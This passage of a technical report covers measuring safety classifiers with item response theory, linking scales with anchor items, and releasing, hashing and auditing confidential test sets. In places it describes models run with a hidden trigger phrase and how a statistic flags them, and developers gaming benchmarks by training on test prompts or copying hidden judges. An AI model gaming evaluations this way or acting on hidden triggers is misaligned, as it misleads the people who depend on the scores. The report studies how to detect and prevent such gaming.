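The model also shows how much an answer reveals about the test-taker's ability. Let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P). Because P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to a(x − P). Statisticians define the information in an answer as the variance of this slope, and x has variance P(1 − P), so

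I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the formulas give:

| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.10 |

The information peaks at ability 1, where the outcome is least predictable. It adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With items like this one, a tester needs 29 to measure an ability of 1 with a standard error of 0.25, but 158 to measure an ability of 3 equally well. A test of easy items therefore needs many items to compare good classifiers precisely.

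Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average ability in the group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Some versions of the model add a third parameter, the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets the item right. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) points out that when the test-takers are classifiers, a high value of this parameter may indicate a shortcut in the item.

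Discrimination can help find wrong labels. If an item's label is wrong, the best classifiers are the most likely to "fail" it, so its discrimination should be negative. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019) tested this in *β³-IRT* with 12 classifiers, three of which ignored the input. The task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the researchers had flipped 20% of the test labels. Most of the items with negative discrimination were mislabelled. The method needs classifiers whose own training data are nearly free of errors, which is hard to ensure with safety data.

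A tester can use this idea without fitting a model. If nine of ten reference classifiers fail an item and the one that passes is the weakest, the tester should check the item's label.

### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The correct response was to refuse a harmful request on most of the benchmarks, to answer on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and to answer truthfully on TruthfulQA.

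The researchers found that a single "safety" ability could not explain the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. This analysis used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. Some statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, so the only secure finding is that there is more than one.

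They also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each factor, and tried them on models that had not been used to choose the items. For refusal strictness, the error in predicting the full score was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For contextual harm, it was 0.065 compared with 0.067, an improvement that hardly justifies the work of choosing the items.

Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that is most informative at that ability level. About ten items chosen this way predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

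Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026) tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks with between 29 and 82 models each. They measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 items, while adaptive selection hadn't reached it at 3,000.

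These savings apply to ranking models, not to supporting claims about a classifier's recall. The most informative items are those that about half of comparable test-takers fail, so a classifier's raw recall on them is a poor estimate of its recall on ordinary harmful items. To support a claim of at least 90% recall, the tester still has to count errors on a sample that represents the population the claim covers. A short test is more useful during development, such as for comparing twenty versions of a classifier and choosing two for the full test.

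Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models whose scores are clustered near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from the log-odds scale that IRT uses for ability. Even without fitting a model, the log-odds of 95.7% and 99.9% differ by 3.8. On all six benchmarks, the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, so IRT adds less resolution than the range of abilities suggests.

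One benchmark can also measure several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the answers of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers much better than any with a single ability. Reproducing a song lyric probably depends more on whether a language model has memorised it than on whether it refuses harmful requests. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still fitted the direct and scenario items better than one, but the improvement was smaller.

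### Too few test-takers

Exam boards fit these models to data from thousands of students. Researchers who test AI systems usually have many more items than systems, which can make the fit badly wrong. If an item perfectly separates the stronger systems from the weaker ones, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. The item will then appear highly informative, even though the split may be a coincidence.

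To see how serious this was, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models into two halves and fitted the IRT model to each. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. The figure for HarmBench was 38%. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values, which pull extreme estimates towards the middle, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

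The one-parameter model, which gives all items the same discrimination, requires fewer estimates. Stewart and colleagues got a prediction error (log-loss; lower is better) of 0.330 with the one-parameter model and 0.470 with the two-parameter model, each with a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations differ between items, and statistical tests rejected the simpler model on all eight of their benchmarks. But with a small group, a tester may do better with the simpler model's slightly wrong assumption than with hundreds of badly estimated discriminations.

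Difficulties seem easier to estimate than discriminations. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports fits to only 12 language models, on benchmarks that mostly cover mathematics and coding. Refitting with one model left out at a time gave difficulties that had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. Each refit keeps 11 of the 12 models, so this test is less demanding than splitting the group in half, and it can't show what would happen with 12 different models.

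### What has to change for classifiers

The two large IRT studies of safety benchmarks tested how language models answer requests, not how classifiers label them. The pool of 192 models includes one classifier, Llama Guard 4, but the researchers scored its output as if it were a chatbot's. A classifier gets an item right when its verdict matches the item's label. Scoring it doesn't require a second model to judge whether an answer was a refusal, which removes one source of error. But the accuracy of the labels matters more, because each wrong label counts against the classifiers that are right.

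Each test-taker has to be a classifier at a particular threshold. Running the same classifier at ten thresholds doesn't provide ten different test-takers, because its ranking of the items never changes. Distinct safety classifiers are scarce. Kang and colleagues ran 19, and Hu and Young ran ten each. Several versions of Llama Guard also provide less information than the same number of unrelated products. A tester can enlarge the group by training dozens of small classifiers on different samples of data, but the measured difficulties will then reflect what is hard for small classifiers.

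Modelling the classifiers' scores instead of their yes-or-no verdicts may give more information from a small group, but it can underrate classifiers that give cautious probabilities. This happened when Chen and colleagues modelled probabilities. AdaBoost labelled 77.5% of the digits correctly but got the lowest ability of the nine non-trivial classifiers, because it gave the correct label an average probability of only 56%. Naive Bayes was right 64.3% of the time and got a much higher ability. Cautious probabilities don't make a filter worse if its threshold is well chosen. A tester who wants to use scores should first make them comparable across classifiers, for example by replacing each score with its rank among the same classifier's scores on a fixed set of ordinary messages.

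Differences in policy are harder to deal with. Psychologists check for differential item functioning, which means that an item is unusually hard for one group of people compared with others of the same overall ability. Stewart and colleagues ran this check on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When they matched the models on a single HarmBench score, 13 items favoured one developer's models, but only one did when they scored the three types of request separately. Fitting each harm category separately might likewise remove many apparent oddities among classifiers with different policies. But even the HarmBench comparison had only 21 models from one developer and 11 from the other, and a tester with ten classifiers can do little more than read the suspicious items.

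A fitted model can also reveal unusual patterns in one test-taker's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models to be extra cautious about one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. They used a statistic that measures how improbable a set of answers is, given the language model's estimated ability. It flagged at least 80% of these runs, but also 10% of normal models. The same statistic might identify a classifier that had memorised some of the hardest test items, because such a classifier would pass those items and fail easier ones. It would not identify one that had memorised the whole test, because those answers would look like the answers of a very able classifier. Nobody seems to have tried this with safety classifiers.

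### Separate scales for harmful and acceptable items

The tester should fit one scale to the harmful items and another to the acceptable ones. Here is why. Imagine that a classifier's score for an item varies a little with the wording, around a typical value m, and that the classifier flags the item if the score is above a threshold t. If the variation follows a logistic curve, the chance of a correct verdict is

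σ(m − t) for a harmful item, and σ(t − m) for an acceptable one.

The threshold has opposite signs in the two formulas. Take a harmful item with a typical score of 4 and an acceptable near miss with a typical score of 2. With the threshold at 3, the classifier labels each correctly 73% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 2 makes the classifier flag more items. The harmful item becomes easier (88%) and the acceptable one harder (50%), although the classifier's ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

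No single ability can describe this change, because it would have to rise and fall at once. If the reference classifiers differ mainly in how readily they flag items, a single scale will mostly measure that readiness, and one class of items will get negative discriminations. Both of the 2026 studies used priors that force discrimination to be positive. Such priors tend to make items that would otherwise have negative discriminations look uninformative, and a short test built from the results would leave them out. The resulting test could consist almost entirely of harmful items, and a classifier that flags everything would get nearly full marks on it.

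The benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study show the same opposition. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.77 and −0.67. Averaging the three unreversed scores therefore cancelled much of the signal. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three measured strictness, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the models' ranking by average score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79 without the reversal. The average with reversed scores is easy to measure, but it rewards refusing harmless requests, so it is unsuitable as a measure of safety.

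That evidence comes from chatbots, but classifiers show a similar pattern. Among the six systems in the earlier table from Hu's study, those that flagged more acceptable items generally missed fewer harmful ones, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Because there are only six systems, chosen to illustrate a range, they are weak evidence of how strong the pattern is in general. The argument from the threshold doesn't depend on this correlation. If the best classifiers in a group did well on both kinds of item, the correlation could be positive, but moving a classifier's threshold would still make it better on one kind and worse on the other.

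With two scales, the tester can see both how good a classifier is and whether it tends to flag items or pass them. In the simple model above, lowering the threshold by one unit raises the ability on harmful items by one and lowers the ability on acceptable items by one, so their sum stays the same. Alternatively, the tester can set each reference classifier's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate on the same validation data. The harmful scale then measures how hard the items are for classifiers matched in this way.

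Measuring the difficulty of acceptable items requires many near misses, which are acceptable items that resemble violations. Suppose ten reference classifiers each flag 0.1% of 3,000 ordinary messages. They will raise about 30 false alarms in total, so at least 2,970 messages will have none, and the tester can't rank those by difficulty. Near misses cause enough false alarms for the tester to estimate their difficulty. For ordinary messages, the tester can report just the false positive rate.

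### Anchor items

If two testers fit the model to different test sets with different reference classifiers, a difficulty of 1 may not mean the same thing on both scales, because each scale's zero and unit depend on the classifiers used to set it. To connect the scales, the testers can include some of the same items in both sets. These shared items are called anchor items.

A simple method uses the average and spread of the anchors' difficulties. To convert from the new scale to the old one, the tester calculates

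b(old) = A · b(new) + B

where A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new scale, and B is their average on the old scale minus A times their average on the new one. Abilities convert by the same formula, and discriminations are divided by A, which leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the new scale and 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 on the old one. Then A is 0.8 and B is 1.0. If a typical harmful item in the new set has a difficulty of 0.5 on the new scale, its difficulty on the old scale is 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.4. If a typical item in the old set has a difficulty of 0.9, the new set is harder by 0.5. With a discrimination of 1.5, a classifier of ability 2 should catch about 84% of typical old items and 71% of typical new ones. The difference in difficulty would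 therefore be enough to explain a drop of 13 points, but not a drop of 30.

Three anchors are far too few in practice. If one becomes easier for an unrelated reason, the whole new set appears to change in difficulty. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for spotting items that behave differently in different groups, explains that adding sound anchors makes the link more precise, but adding unsound ones distorts it. Testers can start with a provisional set of anchors, remove those whose difficulties have shifted relative to the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. The final comparison should account for the remaining uncertainty in A and B. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) does this by recalculating the link for many plausible values of the item parameters.

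Anchors should cover the full range of difficulty and all the harm categories on both the harmful and acceptable scales. A translated item may not work as an anchor. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that some translated school mathematics problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range. The difficulty of safety test items may shift more, because slang and veiled threats probably translate less faithfully than arithmetic.

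Contamination of the anchors is especially troublesome. If the newer reference classifiers were trained on the anchors, the anchors will look easy next to the rest of the new set, and the formula will rate the other new items as harder than they are. A classifier that memorised the old set and does badly on the new one will then seem to have scored worse because the new test is harder. The tester would miss the memorisation they were looking for, so anchors need to be kept at least as secret as the rest of the test set.

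Testers who can't share items can link the scales by giving both tests to the same classifiers, whose abilities then serve as the common points in place of the anchors' difficulties. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this method to join groups of items that they had fitted separately, using thousands of language models that had answered every item. Two companies with confidential test sets could each run the same open classifiers in-house and exchange only the results. They would need a good number of classifiers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a link between versions of an AI benchmark takes about 23 to 31 shared systems, assuming the new systems are no noisier or more bunched together than those already measured.

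### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which classifiers were used to estimate it, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn about their own results for language models. In the Gemini tests, attacks in very long prompts were the hardest of the five kinds for the linear probe, which averages over the whole prompt, but the second easiest for the selected probe, which doesn't. A tester who estimated difficulty using only averaging probes would rate those attacks hardest, even though a developer whose probe doesn't average would find them easy.

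As classifiers improve, the easiest items stop being informative. Three of the four sets of harmful requests that Stewart and colleagues considered had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, too high to tell most current models apart. At the other extreme, if no reference classifier labels an item correctly, the data can't show whether it is slightly or vastly too hard, so all such items get effectively the same difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends updating the fitted model regularly with results from newer systems.

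Testers shouldn't have to re-estimate every item's difficulty at each update. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) keeps the item parameters fixed while it estimates the abilities of language models from successive half-years, so that all the estimates are on one scale. This works as long as systems improve on the items generally. If developers train their classifiers on one published jailbreak, only the items that use it become much easier, and their old difficulty estimates no longer hold. Testers should refit the item parameters from time to time and look for items whose difficulty has changed relative to the anchor items.

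It helps to keep running some of the old reference classifiers alongside new ones. The ones kept should be open models that the tester can store, because a company can change a hosted model without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one hosted language model twice, two months apart, and its scored results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with the 2% or so they expected from ordinary variation. A published difficulty profile of a confidential test set should include the names, versions and thresholds of the reference classifiers, and the date of the run.

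## Deciding what to publish about a confidential test set

Outsiders can learn something about a confidential test set from its difficulty profile without seeing any items. The owner can usually publish much more, often including some of the items. How much depends on why the others are secret, and the reason can vary by item.

### Levels of release

| Level | Who can read the items | What outsiders can check |
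|---|---|---|
| Open items | Everyone | Every label, and every score if they can run the classifier |
| Public sample, hidden remainder | Everyone for the sample, only the owner for the rest | The style and labelling of the sample |
| Access on application | People whom the owner or a committee approves | Everything, but only the approved people can check it |
| Scores only | The owner | What the owner discloses about the set |

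If the owner is worried about contamination, publishing a sample of the test set and hiding the rest works well. The sample does no harm as long as it doesn't count towards the score. The owner can also publish the hidden items later, after replacing them with new ones.

Publishing only a sample, or waiting until the test is over, doesn't make hazardous items safe to release. One set of working instructions for a weapon is dangerous even if the other 999 items stay hidden, and it is still dangerous after the test is over. Any public sample should therefore come from the harmless strata, and the hazardous items should be shared only with approved experts, if at all.

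Publishing only a sample doesn't solve a privacy problem, because it still exposes the people whose messages are in it. The owner can ask those people for consent, remove identifying details, or admit researchers under a contract. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* lists the usual conditions for data that the US National Institutes of Health release only to approved researchers. These conditions limit how the data may be used, who may see them and whether anyone may pass them on, and can also cover storage, the reporting of leaks and the destruction of copies. Alternatively, the owner can keep the messages and run other people's classifiers on them, as the TREC spam track did.

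If possessing the test material is a crime, only bodies with legal permission can hold it, and everyone else gets only the scores. A test set's commercial value justifies charging for access, but not hiding how the owner chose and labelled the items.

Different parts of a test set can have different levels of access. A chat service might publish its near misses, let approved biologists read its weapons items, and release only scores on its logged conversations.

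### AILuminate's tiers

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots with prompts that invite harmful answers. The way it divides and releases those prompts would also suit a test of classifiers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts, and developers can get the rest on request. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential and bases the published grades only on them. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

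MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so the two sets should be equally difficult without any matching, which makes a gap in scores easy to interpret. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 1.5% of the official ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the developer fitted the chatbot to the practice set. If the practice score came from only the 1,200 public prompts, the same gap would be about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

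The comparison could still miss some overfitting. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common seed. If both sets contain variants of the same seed, a chatbot trained on the practice prompts will also do better on the official prompts from that seed.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model through its owner's interface shows the owner the prompts in plain text. Companies whose chatbots take the official test therefore receive its prompts. Contracts and promises not to keep logs may not prevent the prompts from getting into training data by accident. MLCommons can use its reserve prompts to detect this, because a chatbot trained on the official prompts should do worse on fresh ones. Trask and colleagues' trial of secure enclaves, which the next section covers, used reserve prompts that no model had processed.

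Prompts can also leak from the people who wrote them. MLCommons forbids its suppliers to license the same prompts to anyone else, but according to the checklist in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, it didn't search the web for copies.

MLCommons also keeps secret which models judge the chatbots' answers. These models are themselves safety classifiers, so a developer with a copy could block every answer it flags and get a perfect score. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the judging models are wrong, and an AILuminate grade therefore depends on both hidden prompts and hidden classifiers.

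Publishers have to document such tiers exactly. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the downloadable prompts as a random tenth of the official test, while Ghosh and colleagues and MLCommons' release announcement describe them as a tenth of the practice set. The first description is probably a mistake, but if it were right, a tenth of the official prompts would be on the open web.

### Blinded tests and managed access in DNA screening

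Companies that make DNA to order use software classifiers to look for sequences from dangerous organisms. The people who test these classifiers face the same choice about what to release.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences identified only by numbers and withheld the labels. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and had an overall accuracy above 97%. In most disagreements, a single tool differed from the rest. The disagreements arose because the tools used different methods or their developers defined a sequence of concern differently.

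Withholding only the labels lets developers run their tools on their own machines. It prevents them from tuning a tool to the labels, but they can still look the sequences up or label them by hand. NIST (2025) has since published the set with its labels. Developers can now use it to find faults in their tools, but a new tool's score on it no longer comes from a blind test.

Microsoft restricts access more tightly to data and code from its own research on DNA screening. According to its *When AI Meets Biology*, people request access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes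 non-disclosure terms.

The arrangement also allows the material to be declassified if the risk subsides, and it includes a procedure for handing the material on if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the arrangement. The journal *Science* accepted these terms when it published the research.

Having an outside committee decide who gets access keeps Microsoft from choosing who may check its work. But no committee can take back what an approved user has read, and a capable researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to prove a legitimate purpose. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which covers software rather than test data, recommends scaling access to risk and balancing security against fair access. If a committee published its criteria and the number of applications it refused, others could judge whether it was following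 these recommendations.

### Encryption, marker strings and licences

An owner who releases items can guard against contamination most simply by publishing them in an encrypted file with the password next to it. People can still open the file, but software that collects web pages for training data will normally get only unreadable text. The protection ends when somebody uploads a decrypted copy.

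A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random string that the owner puts in every file of the test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can check whether a language model can complete the string, which would suggest that it trained on such a document. The method depends on developers doing the search, and it fails when somebody copies an item without the string, for example into a research paper or a translation. A model's inability to complete the string is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't seen the items.

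Licences can forbid training on test items, but breaches are hard to detect. Although MLCommons discourages training on AILuminate's public prompts, it released them under a Creative Commons licence that permits any use, including training, with attribution.

MLCommons has more control over what companies say about their results. It can permanently ban a chatbot from the benchmark for breaking its rules. It permits publication of only official results, not results from the public or practice prompts. This rule stops a company from advertising a score on prompts it has trained on, but it would also stop an independent researcher from publishing a bad score.

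### Proving that the set has not changed

An owner who can change a hidden test set after seeing the scores can favour a particular classifier. Publishing a hash of the test set before the test makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one label in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who later receives the file can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

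An ordinary hash can reveal items that people are able to guess. If the owner hashes each item separately, anybody can hash the prompts in a public collection of jailbreaks and see which ones match. To prevent this, the owner adds a different long random string, called a salt, to each item before hashing it and keeps the salts secret. The full procedure is:

1. Number the items and add a separate salt to each item and its label.
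2. Hash each combination and publish the numbered list of hashes, with a date, somewhere the owner can't edit later.
3. Run the test.
4. Let an auditor choose some numbers at random.
5. Give the auditor those items, labels and salts, so that the auditor can recompute the hashes.

The auditor can then check a sample without seeing the rest of the set. If the owner corrects a label later, the old list should stay public next to the new one.

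A matching hash doesn't show that the test items are good. An owner could also publish hashes for five different sets and later reveal only the one on which its own classifier did best, so it has to say in advance which hash belongs to which test. The hash also doesn't show that the reported scores came from the committed items. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, address a similar problem for secret models. They publish a hash of the model's weights with a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced the stated outputs. The proofs take a lot of computing, and the test inputs in this system are public. For a confidential test set, having an auditor watch the classifier run is simpler.

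### Public substitutes

An owner who can't release the real items may be able to release substitutes that test a classifier in much the same way. These can be redacted items, which are real ones with names or dangerous details removed, or rewritten items, which keep the type of request but change the circumstances. They can also be synthetic items, which are new ones written from a description of the set.

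Any of these changes can make an item easier or harder. A placeholder where a name used to be may help a classifier if it appears mostly in harmful items. Taking the dangerous details out of a request may make it acceptable under the policy. The owner therefore has to validate the substitute, by running the same classifiers at the same thresholds on both sets and comparing the results within each stratum. Here are invented recall figures for four classifiers:

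| Classifier | Direct requests, hidden set | Direct requests, substitute | Disguised requests, hidden set | Disguised requests, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 97% | 70% | 88% |
| B | 93% | 95% | 61% | 84% |
| C | 90% | 91% | 48% | 79% |
| D | 85% | 87% | 40% | 71% |

The substitute ranks the classifiers correctly in both strata. Its recall figures are nearly right for direct requests but 18 to 31 points too high for disguised ones. A buyer could therefore use it to choose between classifiers, but not to find out how many disguised requests the chosen one will miss. The false positive rate on acceptable items needs the same comparison.

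With only four classifiers, the two rankings would agree in any one stratum by chance 1 time in 24, even if the substitute were unrelated to the hidden set.

The owner needs many items to show that a classifier's error rates on the hidden and substitute sets are close. If a classifier has 90% recall on 200 hidden items and on 200 unrelated substitutes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall is about ±6 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±3 points requires about 770 items in each set. Fewer may be enough if each substitute is a rewrite of a particular hidden item, because the owner can then compare results pair by pair.

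The validation will also become outdated once developers train on the public items, because their classifiers will then do better on the substitute than on the hidden set. The owner will have to repeat the comparison with newer classifiers.

### What to disclose about items that nobody may see

Even when the owner releases only scores, it can describe the set. An invented disclosure might read:

> The set contains 800 harmful and 5,000 acceptable English messages. Version 7 of the usage policy defines harm. The acceptable messages come from logs from January to March 2026, and two red teams wrote the harmful ones in April. A separate table gives the number of items and the difficulty profile for each of eight harm categories. Two people labelled each item independently (kappa 0.78), and an adjudicator decided 9% of the labels. Fourteen people have read items from the set, and none of them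 works on a classifier. The developer of filter A paid for the set. The owner has scored 31 classifier versions on it, including 22 versions of filter A.

The last two sentences would change how most readers see a good score for filter A. Its developer paid for the test and has had 22 attempts at it. Repeated attempts can raise a score even if nobody leaks an item, as a later section explains.

The research organisation Epoch AI was late to disclose such facts about FrontierMath, a largely hidden set of very hard mathematics problems that it developed. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and then announced a record score on it for its model o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the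 FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it can't see. Epoch AI also admits there that it had not been clear enough about the relationship.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access, but readers who saw the o3 score without knowing about the access had no reason to ask whether it had.

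Publishing too much detail can defeat the purpose of keeping the test set confidential. If the owner names the exact jailbreak template behind a stratum, developers can train on that template. Describing a stratum as three messages from one small hospital may reveal who wrote them. Harm categories, broad source types and date ranges usually give readers enough detail without causing either problem.

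### Errors that stay hidden

Confidential labels can stay wrong for a long time. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

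The first estimate is very unlikely to be the result of chance in sampling. If 42% of the problems had errors and reviewers recognised every one, they would find at most one bad problem in even a sample of 20 only about 3 times in 10,000. The set grew after 2024, and the later review may have counted smaller faults, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the early reviewers probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked.

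Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's account of the update, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly the same. The old version was therefore nearly as good for picking the best model, but its scores understated how many of the problems the models could solve.

Publishing a test set doesn't guarantee that its labels are correct either. *SALUS* (2026) describes an audit of BIRD, a public set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. The auditors checked 200 randomly chosen tasks from the 1,534 in the development set and found errors in 68. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate across the whole set is 28% to 41%. BIRD's maintainers had updated the tasks in November 2025 after their own manual review, but 47 of the 68 faulty tasks were left unchanged. Audits of SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks,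 have also found automatic tests that reject correct solutions.

Anyone can check a public test set for errors. The auditors of BIRD didn't need permission from its maintainers, but outsiders can read only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so they had to wait for Epoch AI to review the rest.

The problem is worse when the owner also sells a product that the benchmark measures. Lakera sells a detector of prompt attacks and owns PINT, a private benchmark for such detectors. Even if every label is right, Lakera decides which attacks to include and how to label borderline cases, and it probably draws on the same experience to build its detector. A competitor that scores badly can't tell whether its product is worse or just follows a different policy.

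Secrecy is still justified when the items are dangerous, illegal or private, because scrutiny would not undo the harm of releasing them. The case for secrecy is weaker when the only worry is contamination. The owner could then publish a large sample, and retire and publish the rest on a schedule, so that every label eventually becomes public.

### Auditing a random sample

An independent auditor can find wrong labels without the owner releasing the test set. The auditor should draw a sample of items after the owner has published the hashes, because an owner who knew the sample in advance could fix only those items. Qualified people then relabel the sample under the written policy, without seeing the original labels or any classifier's verdicts.

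If 299 randomly chosen items contain no wrong labels, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the label error rate is below 1%. If 6 of 300 are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 0.9% to 4.3%. The auditor should sample harmful and acceptable items separately. A few wrong labels would be enough to invalidate a claim about a 0.1% false positive rate, and a sample of 300 could miss them, so the auditor should also read every item labeled acceptable that the classifier flagged.

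The owner can also use an audited sample to calibrate an automatic check of the whole set, as *SALUS* does with its 200 tasks. Suppose a program flags 400 of 5,000 labels as suspicious. In the audited sample, 60% of its flags are right and it finds 80% of the wrong labels. The set then contains about 400 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 300 wrong labels. The owner can start by correcting the wrong labels among the 400 flagged.

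The choice of auditors matters as much as the size of the sample. For *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, four developers of DNA screening tools compared their tools' results and settled conflicts by discussion. This is a good way to discover that people define the task differently. But when all four tools make the same mistake, there is no conflict to discuss, and the item gets the wrong label. Auditors of a safety test set should therefore include people who had no part in building either the set or the classifiers.

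FrontierMath also suggests using more than one method of checking, since an AI-assisted review flagged errors that expert reviewers had apparently missed. If a language model helps check dangerous or private items, it has to run on machines that the test set's owner controls, or the audit itself will leak the test set.

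## Running tests on data that developers may not see

An owner who can't release a test set can still test other people's classifiers on it. The developers send in their classifiers, and the owner runs them on the hidden items and returns the results. The TREC spam track tested e-mail filters this way from 2005 to 2007.

### The TREC spam track

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, organises shared tests of software that searches or sorts text. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo wanted to test spam filters on real mail, but few people will publish their mailboxes, and their correspondents haven't agreed to it. So they used one public collection and three private mailboxes, known as Mr. X, S. B. and T. M. Groups ran their own filters on the public mail and gave them to the holders of the private mailboxes to run on the rest. Cormack reports that in 2005 the spam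 track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages, about 71% of them private.

Every filter had to work with the same toolkit, which did the following:

1. It started the filter.
2. It showed the filter the oldest message. The filter returned a label (spam or not) and a score for how likely the message was to be spam.
3. It told the filter the correct label, as an ideal user would, and the filter could learn from it.
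4. It repeated this for every later message in order of date.
5. It told the filter to delete any files it had created.

The last step matters for privacy, because a filter that learns from private mail may store parts of it. Most safety classifiers don't learn during use, so their testers can skip the third step and keep the labels hidden.

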